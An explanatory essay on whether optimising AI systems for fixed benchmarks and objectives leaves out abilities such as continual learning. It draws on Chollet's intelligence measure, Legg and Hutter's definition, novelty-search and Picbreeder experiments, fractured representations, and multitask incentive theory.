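# Whether a narrow focus on capabilities leaves out parts of general intelligence

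## What the worry claims

General intelligence is the capacity to do, and learn to do, a wide range of tasks well, including unfamiliar ones. An AI system that roughly matched the breadth and level of human cognitive ability would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), although definitions differ. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they aim to build AGI. AI developers work towards it by improving their systems' results on chosen training goals, tests and products. Some researchers worry that a system can improve on all of these while lacking abilities that general intelligence requires.

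The term AGI grew out of an earlier form of this worry. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the name caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field was narrowing. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, these researchers feared that their colleagues had settled for machines that master one game. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everybody else's research, and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

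One present-day example is an assistant that passes professional exams but remembers nothing from yesterday's work. On Monday, a lawyer explains how her firm drafts leases and corrects one of the assistant's mistakes. On Tuesday, it makes the same mistake and she explains again. This example is simplified to make the argument easier to follow. Many current systems do keep notes, and *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) lists memory frameworks that developers have added to language models, along with benchmarks for testing them.

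### How developers train and score an assistant

The assistant is built around the model, a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to increase some quantity, called the objective. In pretraining, the first stage, the objective is success at predicting the next word across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts problems, a grader scores each finished attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

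Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, contrasted the pretraining and reinforcement learning stages in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Pretraining uses all the text there is, so nobody has to think hard about what to include, but in reinforcement learning somebody must decide which problems to set.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The harness is the software around the model, which manages the text the model receives, its stored files and its access to other programs.

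The assistant forgets because its weights stay the same after training. It works from the text of the current conversation, which is gone when the session ends. To retain anything, it would need either weights that keep changing or a harness that saves notes and gives them to the model in the next session. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills after deployment. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two reinforcement learning researchers, includes a complaint that the field should need a special name for what is "just learning".

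### The argument, premise by premise

Critics seldom set the worry out in full. Put in order, it runs:

1. General intelligence needs several components, such as lasting memory, planning and learning from experience.
2. A small set of objectives, benchmarks and products steers AI development.
3. A system can make progress on those targets without having every component.
4. So developers may leave some components out, even while every score they watch goes up.

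A component here is an ability, which need not be a separate part of the machine. Psychology supports the first premise. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general capability involving, among other things, reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter agree that a person who lacked any one of these would cope with fewer situations. However, they do not define intelligence by this list, because other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect.

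Sutskever's account of how companies choose problems for reinforcement learning supports the second premise. He told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has a team producing new training environments, and that these teams, perhaps unintentionally, take inspiration from the tests on which the finished model has to look good. This is hedged hearsay from a competitor. Developers also watch more than benchmarks. Lambert observes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, their headline benchmark scores hardly differed, and people told them apart by using them. The targets therefore include how products perform in use, though somebody still chooses those targets.

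The argument depends most on its third premise, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes the fullest case for it. He argues that once developers settle on an objective, the search for a solution tends to take every available shortcut, "whether this process is gradient descent or human-driven research" (gradient descent is the automatic adjustment of weights). Anything the objective doesn't measure can suffer. His main example is chess. Human players need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning to become good at it, as the cognitive scientist Allen Newell noted in 1973. Deep Blue won by searching through moves, and its builders learned little about those other abilities. Chollet's more recent example is OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2 that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its public release, players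 well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

He also gives a simple example. Suppose a program must learn to label points on a line as true or false, and its training data are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits the data perfectly, but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. But a search for the shortest program that fits the training data would have discarded the stored points, because they seemed unnecessary during training.

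The fourth line uses "may" because a system might acquire an ability it doesn't need as a by-product of learning something else. The premises show only that the component could be missing.

### Necessary overall, unnecessary on every test

An ability can be necessary for general intelligence even if no test requires it, because each test may have its own substitute for the ability. A bar exam doesn't require remembering yesterday, since everything a candidate must know was available long before the exam. If a tester wants an AI assistant to work on a client's file, she can paste the file into the conversation so that the assistant can read it instead of remembering it. If she wants the assistant to follow the firm's drafting habits, she can write a page of instructions. But none of these substitutes provides a year of small corrections that nobody wrote down.

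No one is born knowing law or chess, so a person who is good at either must have learned it. Chollet points out that we rightly infer that this person can learn other things too. That inference does not hold for a machine that reached the same score in a different way. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's score on the bar exam does not mean it can do what a person with that score could do.

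Even some people do well on tests but function badly in daily life. Sutskever described to Patel a man he had read about, whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate, solved small puzzles and seemed fine on tests, yet he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever was retelling the case from memory, so it proves little by itself, but it illustrates the worry that tests can miss a loss that is serious in daily life.

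### Three different conclusions

People who accept the argument often draw three conclusions from it at once, but the evidence for one may not support the others.

The strongest claim is that developers will never build the missing component. This is true only if no future target ever requires it, which is hard to believe if customers notice its absence. For example, lawyers who have to repeat themselves to an assistant every morning will complain, and a rival developer will sell them one that remembers.

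A weaker conclusion is that developers do build the component, but late. The assistant might draft contracts better than most lawyers for years before it can learn a firm's habits, and its users would rely on it in the meantime despite its poor memory. The spread of add-on memory fits this version better than the first, though notes kept in a harness may turn out to be a poor substitute for learning.

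The remaining conclusion is that the component is absent and nobody notices. People can overlook the absence of an ability that would be easy to add, and they can know that a system lacks one that nobody knows how to build. Forgetfulness is a bad example, since users notice it within a day. A better example would be an ability that matters only in rare or slow-moving situations, which tests and ordinary use are unlikely to reach.

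### What counts as missing: two definitions

All of this presupposes some view of what general intelligence is. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition and finds that none is widely accepted. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while the "coffee test" associated with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A system without a body therefore lacks something essential by Wozniak's test, but perhaps very little by OpenAI's definition. Two formal definitions are the most relevant to the worry.

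Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and one whose description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue scores very low. It does superbly in one fairly complex environment and fails in countless simple ones.

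On this definition, a component is missing when its absence lowers the agent's reward. Legg and Hutter give one example where the agent lacks memory and another where it lacks planning. In the first, the agent earns reward only when its action differs from its previous one. An agent that doesn't remember its last action cannot exploit this, but one that remembers two steps back can. In the second, the agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Resting for two turns earns less than a fifth as much as climbing and sliding down, but an agent that looks only one reward ahead will normally stay at the bottom.

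The forgetful assistant has the same problem as the first agent, but on a longer timescale. It loses reward wherever today's best action depends on yesterday's events. The law office adds almost nothing to that loss, however, because such a complicated environment has a tiny weight in the sum. And if the harness supplies notes that let the assistant earn as much reward as memory would, the system as a whole is missing nothing.

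Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Priors are the part of the solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far an adequate solution must depart from what the system began with and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. If no departure is necessary, the difficulty is zero and so is the task's contribution, however high the skill.

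Passing an exam can therefore count for very little if the assistant trained on thousands of past papers, because the difficulty is then small and the experience large. In conversation with Patel, Sutskever compared two students who both do well at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. Patel expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever agreed and added that today's models resemble the first.

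On Chollet's definition, the missing parts of intelligence are those whose absence makes a system need more information to reach the same skill. Forgetting has this effect. Information counts as experience whenever it is new to the system, so the lawyer's explanation counts again every morning, which increases the formula's denominator without increasing skill. For simplicity, Chollet starts the system afresh on each new task, so his basic formula measures forgetting within a task but not a failure to carry lessons from one task to the next. He notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning.

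Neither definition provides a ready-made test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the universal measure is only "asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test, and Chollet's terms also depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Both definitions also face objections of principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify their weights. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful.

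Some who doubt the worry reply that broad enough training produces abilities nobody set out to build. Sutskever himself allowed this possibility when Patel asked whether pretraining might provide the sense of good and bad decisions that the brain-damaged man had lost. Others answer that developers fill gaps once they find them, for instance by using a wider range of problems in reinforcement learning. A third reply is that the human list of abilities is the wrong list. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural".

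## How pursuing a fixed goal can lead away from what it requires

Chollet's shortcut argument concerns abilities that an objective doesn't reward because it can be met without them. A worse problem arises when the goal does require an ability, but early versions of that ability lower the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. Walking requires a rhythm, but the first controllers to produce one usually make the robot fall over. If the score is the distance covered, they lose to controllers that make the robot pitch forward and land far from the start, so the search discards the rhythm and selects for longer falls.

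Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive, meaning that following it leads the search away from the solution. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal, which they call stepping stones, often do not resemble it, so they rank low when scored by their resemblance to the goal. They add that, as a rule of thumb, the danger is greater for more ambitious goals, because people are less able to predict the stepping stones.

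The forgetful legal assistant could have a history like the robot's. Suppose its developer tries letting the model's weights change after deployment, and the first version overwrites some of what the model knew about contract law. The model's exam scores fall, so the developer drops the method and gets the next improvement from a different one. This example is hypothetical, but neural networks do tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new material.

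### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Lehman and Stanley work in evolutionary computation, where programs keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one with a "fitness function", and make the next generation from altered copies of the high scorers. In their experiments, the candidates are small neural networks that steer robots. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) alters the networks by changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. It starts from very small networks, so simple behaviour tends to appear before complicated behaviour.

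Novelty search keeps all of this and replaces only the fitness function. The experimenter first decides how to describe a behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the place where it stopped. A new robot's novelty is its mean distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the new behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. The robots with the highest ρ reproduce. Any robot whose ρ exceeds a set threshold also enters the archive, which makes the same behaviour less rewarding next time. Nothing in this loop rewards getting closer to the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached it only in order to know when to stop.

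Suppose three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), and the goal lies at (8, 0), just behind a wall. Robot A drives straight at the wall and stops at (7, 0). Robot B turns off and stops at (0, 3). With k = 2, A's nearest neighbours among the earlier robots are 1 and 3 units away, or 2 on average, so its novelty is 2. B's are 3 and 5 units away, so its novelty is 4. Novelty search therefore favours B, although a score for closeness to the goal would favour A, which is 1 unit from the goal while B is about 8.5 units away.

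If the archive threshold is 3, B goes in and A does not. A later robot that stops at (0, 4) is then 1 unit from B and 4 units from the robot that never moved, so it scores 2.5, compared with about 4.8 if B were not in the archive. To score high again, a robot has to end up somewhere new, and in a closed maze the unvisited places eventually include the far side of the wall.

### Mazes and walking robots

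Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of reward in two simulated mazes. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The fitness function rewarded it for stopping close to the goal. They ran each method 40 times in each maze, with the same NEAT settings and up to 250,000 trials per run. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores.

In the easier maze, rewarding closeness to the goal and rewarding novelty both led to a solution in every run, but rewarding closeness took 56,334 trials on average and rewarding novelty took 18,274. Random scores led to a solution in 21 of 40 runs. The harder maze has dead ends near the goal, and a robot must first move far away from the goal to reach it. Rewarding novelty solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness solved it in three (a later passage of the paper gives four), which was no better than random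 scores, which solved it in four.

The walking experiment was harder. The controller's only input was whether each foot was touching the ground, and it had 15 simulated seconds to cover as much distance as it could. Novelty search defined a robot's behaviour as the position of its centre of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when distance was the reward. The best robot travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance reward.

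About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Results varied widely between runs, and many of the novelty runs also produced poor walkers. Still, rewarding distance often eliminated the ability needed to cover a long distance.

The networks also differed in size. Those of the best walkers had an average of about 273 connections in the distance runs and about 88 in the novelty runs. In the easier maze, the averages were 67 and 25.

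### Where novelty search fails

Experimenters use their knowledge of the task in novelty search when they choose how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described a maze robot by where it stopped because the task was to reach a particular place. Had they described it by its average speed, the search would have collected fast and slow robots without necessarily exploring the maze.

The maze's outer walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them from the hard maze, robots could score highly for novelty by driving in new directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which was not significantly different.

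Novelty search can still work, however, when there are many possible behaviours. In another test, Lehman and Stanley put the walls back and described each robot by 200 points along its route, or 400 numbers, and performance hardly changed. They suggest that the search avoided endless pointless variations because NEAT tries simple networks first. Novelty search did worse in the open maze because robots could easily do something new by driving off into the empty space, which taught them nothing about walls.

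Another variant used the same measurement as the fitness function, distance from the goal, but rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This was far worse than describing robots by where they stopped, because robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal. But it was better than rewarding short distances, so part of the problem was how the search used the measurement.

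Rewarding only novelty also provides no pressure to refine solutions. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest finding rough solutions by novelty and tuning them with an objective, or rewarding both at once. They report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but a mixture of novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. Later methods often build in such a mixture. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, keeps the best-scoring solution of each behavioural type, so a solution can survive by being different or by scoring better than others of its type.

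Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. They conclude that an objective is only one of several sources of guidance. But the paper's last line, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them," makes a bolder claim than that.

### Breeding pictures, and failing to breed them again

The bolder claim draws heavily on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site produced 15 altered descendants. They could publish a result for others to continue from. The first images were abstract blobs and stripes, but after many rounds people had found butterflies, cars, apples and a skull.

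A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it receives the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns a shade or colour. NEAT alters these networks from one generation to the next.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same software could find six of these pictures again when given them as targets. They replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that measured how closely each image matched the target, point by point. They also increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran the search 20 times for each picture, with 30,000 generations per run.

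| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations: original | Generations: targeted (mean) | Connections: original | Connections: targeted (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 57 | none |

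The searches failed because the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which a search for skulls would have thrown away. Visitors had kept these images because they were attractive in their own right. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would have made matters worse, since it would have penalised the doughnut more severely for not being a skull.

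Even when the targeted search reproduced the crescent, the resulting networks were at least twice as complex as the original. The search patched one part of the picture after another to match the target, and each patch added structure.

However, the comparison is uneven, because Picbreeder's visitors could stop at any image they liked, while the targeted search had to produce one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley say that visitors who arrived wanting a specific image often found the site frustrating, and that breeding the skull again from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a human. They respond that a search should be judged by the range of interesting things it produces, since nature never evolved the same organism twice either. That standard is reasonable for a source of discoveries, but it offers little to people who want one particular thing, such as AGI.

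The experiment also added a target and removed the people choosing the images at the same time, so either change could explain the result. People's liking for symmetry and recognisable shapes may account for much of Picbreeder's success. Nobody made choices of that kind in the maze and walking experiments. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) mentions a re-creation of Picbreeder in which AI agents do the choosing, which should help separate the two explanations.

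### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, a different kind of search that developers use to train language models, reaches the skull easily. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, used it to train a network to draw the skull.

The Picbreeder network was a sparse tangle of connections, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train a network of that design. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewrote the original as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to match the skull at every point, and it did so without difficulty in 100,000 steps. Whether an objective is deceptive thus depends on the search method and the network as well as the goal. Since developers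 train large, densely connected networks by gradient descent, Woolley and Stanley's failures are weak evidence that today's training cannot reach its targets.

Kumar and colleagues worry about how the trained network draws the skull. Each neuron in these networks responds more or less strongly at every point of the picture, so its responses also form a picture. Putting the neurons' pictures in order shows how the network builds the skull step by step.

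In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron images, and the rest repeat earlier ones to pass information along. In the trained network, the neuron images are a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed shapes that look little like a skull. The symmetry appears only in the final output, not in any of the 12 inner layers.

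Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which is called a "weight sweep". In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In a network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing single weights in the trained skull network bends and smears the image, usually destroying its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues selected the published examples, but they say they chose flattering ones for both networks, and they released the complete set.

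Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea through several unconnected pieces, as when it draws the left and right halves of a symmetrical face separately. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They compare the fractured entangled kind to copy-pasted code and the unified factored kind to well-organised software.

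Their hypothesis is that training a network towards a specific objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce the fractured and entangled kind. They expect it to harm three abilities in particular:

- Generalisation suffers where examples are few, because a rule learned in one setting may not carry over to another.
- Creativity suffers because making a new skull requires varying the old one without ruining it.
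- Continual learning suffers because an improvement to one copy of a skill leaves the other copies unchanged. If a network does arithmetic separately for physics and for calculus, a better method learned in one would not help in the other.

If so, a network could match its target perfectly, as the skull network did, and still lack something it would need for the next task. No test of the picture itself would reveal the problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that two representations can fit all the ordinary data equally well but give different predictions about what would happen after an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the process that produces the data.

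Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which features appeared. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry between generations 20 and 36, then something face-like, and then the skull at generation 74. The skull inherited its symmetry from its ancestors. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture and had no earlier regularity to build on.

They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple, and with a more standard type of neuron, and saw the same contrast each time. They also considered whether the trained network might be organised in a way that single neurons don't show. Combining the neurons differently did not reveal a tidier structure, and changing many weights at once in random directions still spoiled the image.

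This evidence is limited to three small pictures, which readers judge largely by eye. A weight sweep shows what happens when someone changes a weight, but not how quickly the network would learn a new skull with further training. The trained network was also trained on only one image, while the Picbreeder network descended from dozens of different images that people had liked. That varied history may matter more than the absence of a goal.

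Kumar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the work a position paper and say they do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training. They don't know how much of the effect comes from the way NEAT starts with small networks and grows them, or what would happen if a network learned to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. The network might at some point learn that skulls are symmetrical and reorganise itself, or it might just accumulate more patches.

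### Signs of the problem in larger models

A language model is trained on far more than one skull, so the important question for AI is whether the problem persists with many examples. Kumar and colleagues offer several hints that it does. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but failed when the hand belonged to an ape. It could also replace chosen numbers in a list, but made mistakes when replacing chosen words in a sentence.

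These are a handful of attempts with models that developers have since replaced, and some of the results have other explanations. For example, changing one word in a sentence can require changing another, unlike changing a number in a list. If "I" becomes "you", "am" would normally become "are", and making that change was one of GPT-4o's errors.

Studies of models' internals are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board using a large collection of local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to one particular square and two neighbouring squares are occupied. Other researchers found that language models often do arithmetic with a similar set of partial rules. These findings show fracture, but not that a fixed objective caused it, since there is no open-ended version of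 these models for comparison.

The hypothesis is also difficult to refute from behaviour alone. When a newer model stops making an error, Kumar and colleagues allow that it may have unified its knowledge, but suggest that it may instead have covered the gap with another patch. The model's behaviour would look the same in either case, so deciding between them requires measuring its internal structure.

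*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports one such measurement that points the other way. It examined Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and found that information about neighbouring words was better separated in the larger models. This suggests that size reduces one form of entanglement. But the measurement concerned pairs and triples of words, so it provides little evidence about whether a large model has one method of adding or many.

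A different kind of test is to change the training and see whether the internal structure improves. Sheppard and colleagues, who again include Lehman and Stanley, did this in 2026. While the main network trains, a second, smaller network tries to compress its neuron images and reconstruct them. Training then rewards the main network for two things at once, doing its task and having neuron images that are easy to compress:

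total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where training tries to make the loss small and λ sets how much regularity counts. Sheppard and colleagues start λ at zero and raise it gradually, so that the main network can begin learning its task first. The small network trains only on the responses it already reconstructs best, otherwise it might learn to accommodate the irregular ones. A network that learned the Picbreeder butterfly in this way had visibly more regular neuron images than one trained without the extra reward.

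They also tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (here at 97). Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. In one ordinary run, the network learned its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new ones. The most effective version of the extra reward cut the median number of steps needed to reach 99% by a factor of about 12, compared with a baseline that already used weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small.

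The count includes the main network's training steps but not the work of training the second network. Modular division is also unusually regular, so a reward for regularity should suit it. Even so, the result weakens the claim that fixed goals are to blame for poorly organised networks. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that open-ended search might be the way to get well-organised networks, but here gradient descent produced more regular networks when researchers kept the fixed goal and added a second one.

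### From search algorithms to research communities

Stanley and Lehman extended their argument well beyond algorithms in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that great achievements depend on stepping stones that do not resemble them. People who measure every step by its closeness to the achievement will reject those stepping stones, and they will reject more of them when the achievement is more distant. In their view, people would do better to collect whatever is new and interesting and see where it leads. Kumar and colleagues cite the book when they write that the stepping stones to major technological advances often originally had some other purpose, though they give no data for this.

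Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later used the chips to train neural networks. A committee planning the route to AI in 1990 would probably not have funded better video game graphics. Woolley and Stanley point to nature, which produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain with no final objective.

But such examples show only that discoveries can come without a plan, not that planning prevents them. The first aeroplane builders aimed at flight and achieved it, using petrol engines that others had developed for other machines. An explicit goal seems to work well once most of the stepping stones are in place. The argument against ambitious objectives therefore applies to AGI only if important stepping stones are still missing, which the two sides of this debate dispute.

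Researchers also differ from the fitness function in the maze, which measured only distance. A person who sees robots piling up in a dead end can understand why and change the score. Lehman and Stanley discuss a version of this in which experimenters set increasingly difficult tasks leading up to the final one. They object that somebody has to know the right series of tasks, which is hardest for the most ambitious goals. That is true, but researchers can correct the series as they go. Unlike a simple fitness function, an AI laboratory can also accept a temporary fall in scores if it has reason to expect a later gain.

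A search stops improving when it reaches a dead end, as the robots did in the hard maze. Steadily rising scores are therefore some evidence that developers have not reached one yet. But they are not evidence against a fractured representation, since the trained skull network had one and still scored nearly perfectly. So if today's objectives are misleading AI research, the damage is more likely to show up when systems have to learn something new than when they do the tasks they were trained on.

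Abandoning the goal would also have a drawback. Novelty search worked in the closed maze because there were only so many places to go. Research is unbounded, and nobody can list every possible behaviour in it, so it is more like the open maze, where novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100. Researchers rewarded only for novelty could produce new but useless work indefinitely. Human judgement of what is interesting may prevent this, as it did on Picbreeder, but then the quality of that judgement matters at least as much as the absence of an objective.

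Picbreeder also shows that individuals can have goals without the whole system having one. Some visitors arrived with a particular picture in mind, but they wanted different pictures, and anyone could build on what another had left behind. A research field can work in the same way if its laboratories pursue different things and publish what they find along the way. The danger that Stanley and Lehman describe is greatest when most laboratories pursue the same few targets, because few others are then left to keep working on an idea that lowers those scores.

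## How tests, money and stated goals decide which abilities get built

Laboratories often pursue the same few targets because some abilities are much easier to score than others. A computer can mark a thousand exam answers in seconds, but finding out whether an assistant becomes more useful to a law firm over a year requires observing its work there for the whole year. So developers adopt the exam, publish their results and compare themselves with rivals. Customers and investors start to look at the scores too. Once a better score brings in money, developers put more people and computing power into raising it, which leaves less of both for abilities that no popular test measures.

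Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that most benchmarks test a model working alone, partly because ethics approval, recruitment and coordination slow down research with human participants. These benchmarks seldom check whether a model asks a good question when its instructions are unclear, admits uncertainty, or adapts to the person it is working with. They cite a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do. The paper is mostly argument, however, and does not measure how developers divide their effort.

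### Dividing effort between two tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in schools. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and drill the basic skills on the exam.

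In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between a measured task, m, and an unmeasured one, u. Her employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of m. Effort has a personal cost, C, and she chooses m and u to maximise

α × m − C(m, u)

A worker who earns a bonus only for measured work keeps doing it until one more unit would be unpleasant enough to offset the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she also does some unmeasured work, but stops when doing more would be unpleasant.

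To put invented numbers on this, suppose that

C = ½m² + ½u² + ½mu − 6(m + u)

The last term is her enjoyment of the work. The ½mu term makes the tasks compete, since doing more of one makes the other more tiring. Her choices then satisfy two equations:

m + ½u − 6 = α

u + ½m − 6 = 0

Suppose also that each unit of measured work is worth 3 to the employer and each unit of unmeasured work is worth 6.

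| Bonus per measured unit | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Value to employer | Extra cost to worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 24 |

A bonus of 3 doubles the measured output, which would look like rapid progress to anyone watching the score. But the more valuable unmeasured work halves, so the employer gains nothing from the worker's extra effort.

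Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the case where the worker does some of each task:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task's own cost rises. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement. If the measurement is exact, the denominator equals 1 and the best bonus in the example is 3 − 6 × ½ = 0, so the employer should pay no bonus for the measured work even though it is useful. If the unmeasured work were worth only 2 per unit, the best bonus would be 2.

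The answer also depends on whether the tasks compete. Suppose that practising one makes the other easier, so the term in the cost is −½mu. The worker now does 12 units of each task without a bonus. A bonus of 3 raises the measured task to 16 units and the unmeasured one to 14, so rewarding one ability also increases the other. Much of the disagreement about narrow capability focus is over which of these cases is closer to AI training.

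The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model sets the bonus herself and knows what the unmeasured work is worth. An AI company's rewards for high scores, by contrast, come from customers, investors and publicity, so the company can't simply remove them, and it may not know which abilities it is neglecting. It could still use one of the model's remedies, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, it could fund a team to work on continual learning regardless of benchmark scores.

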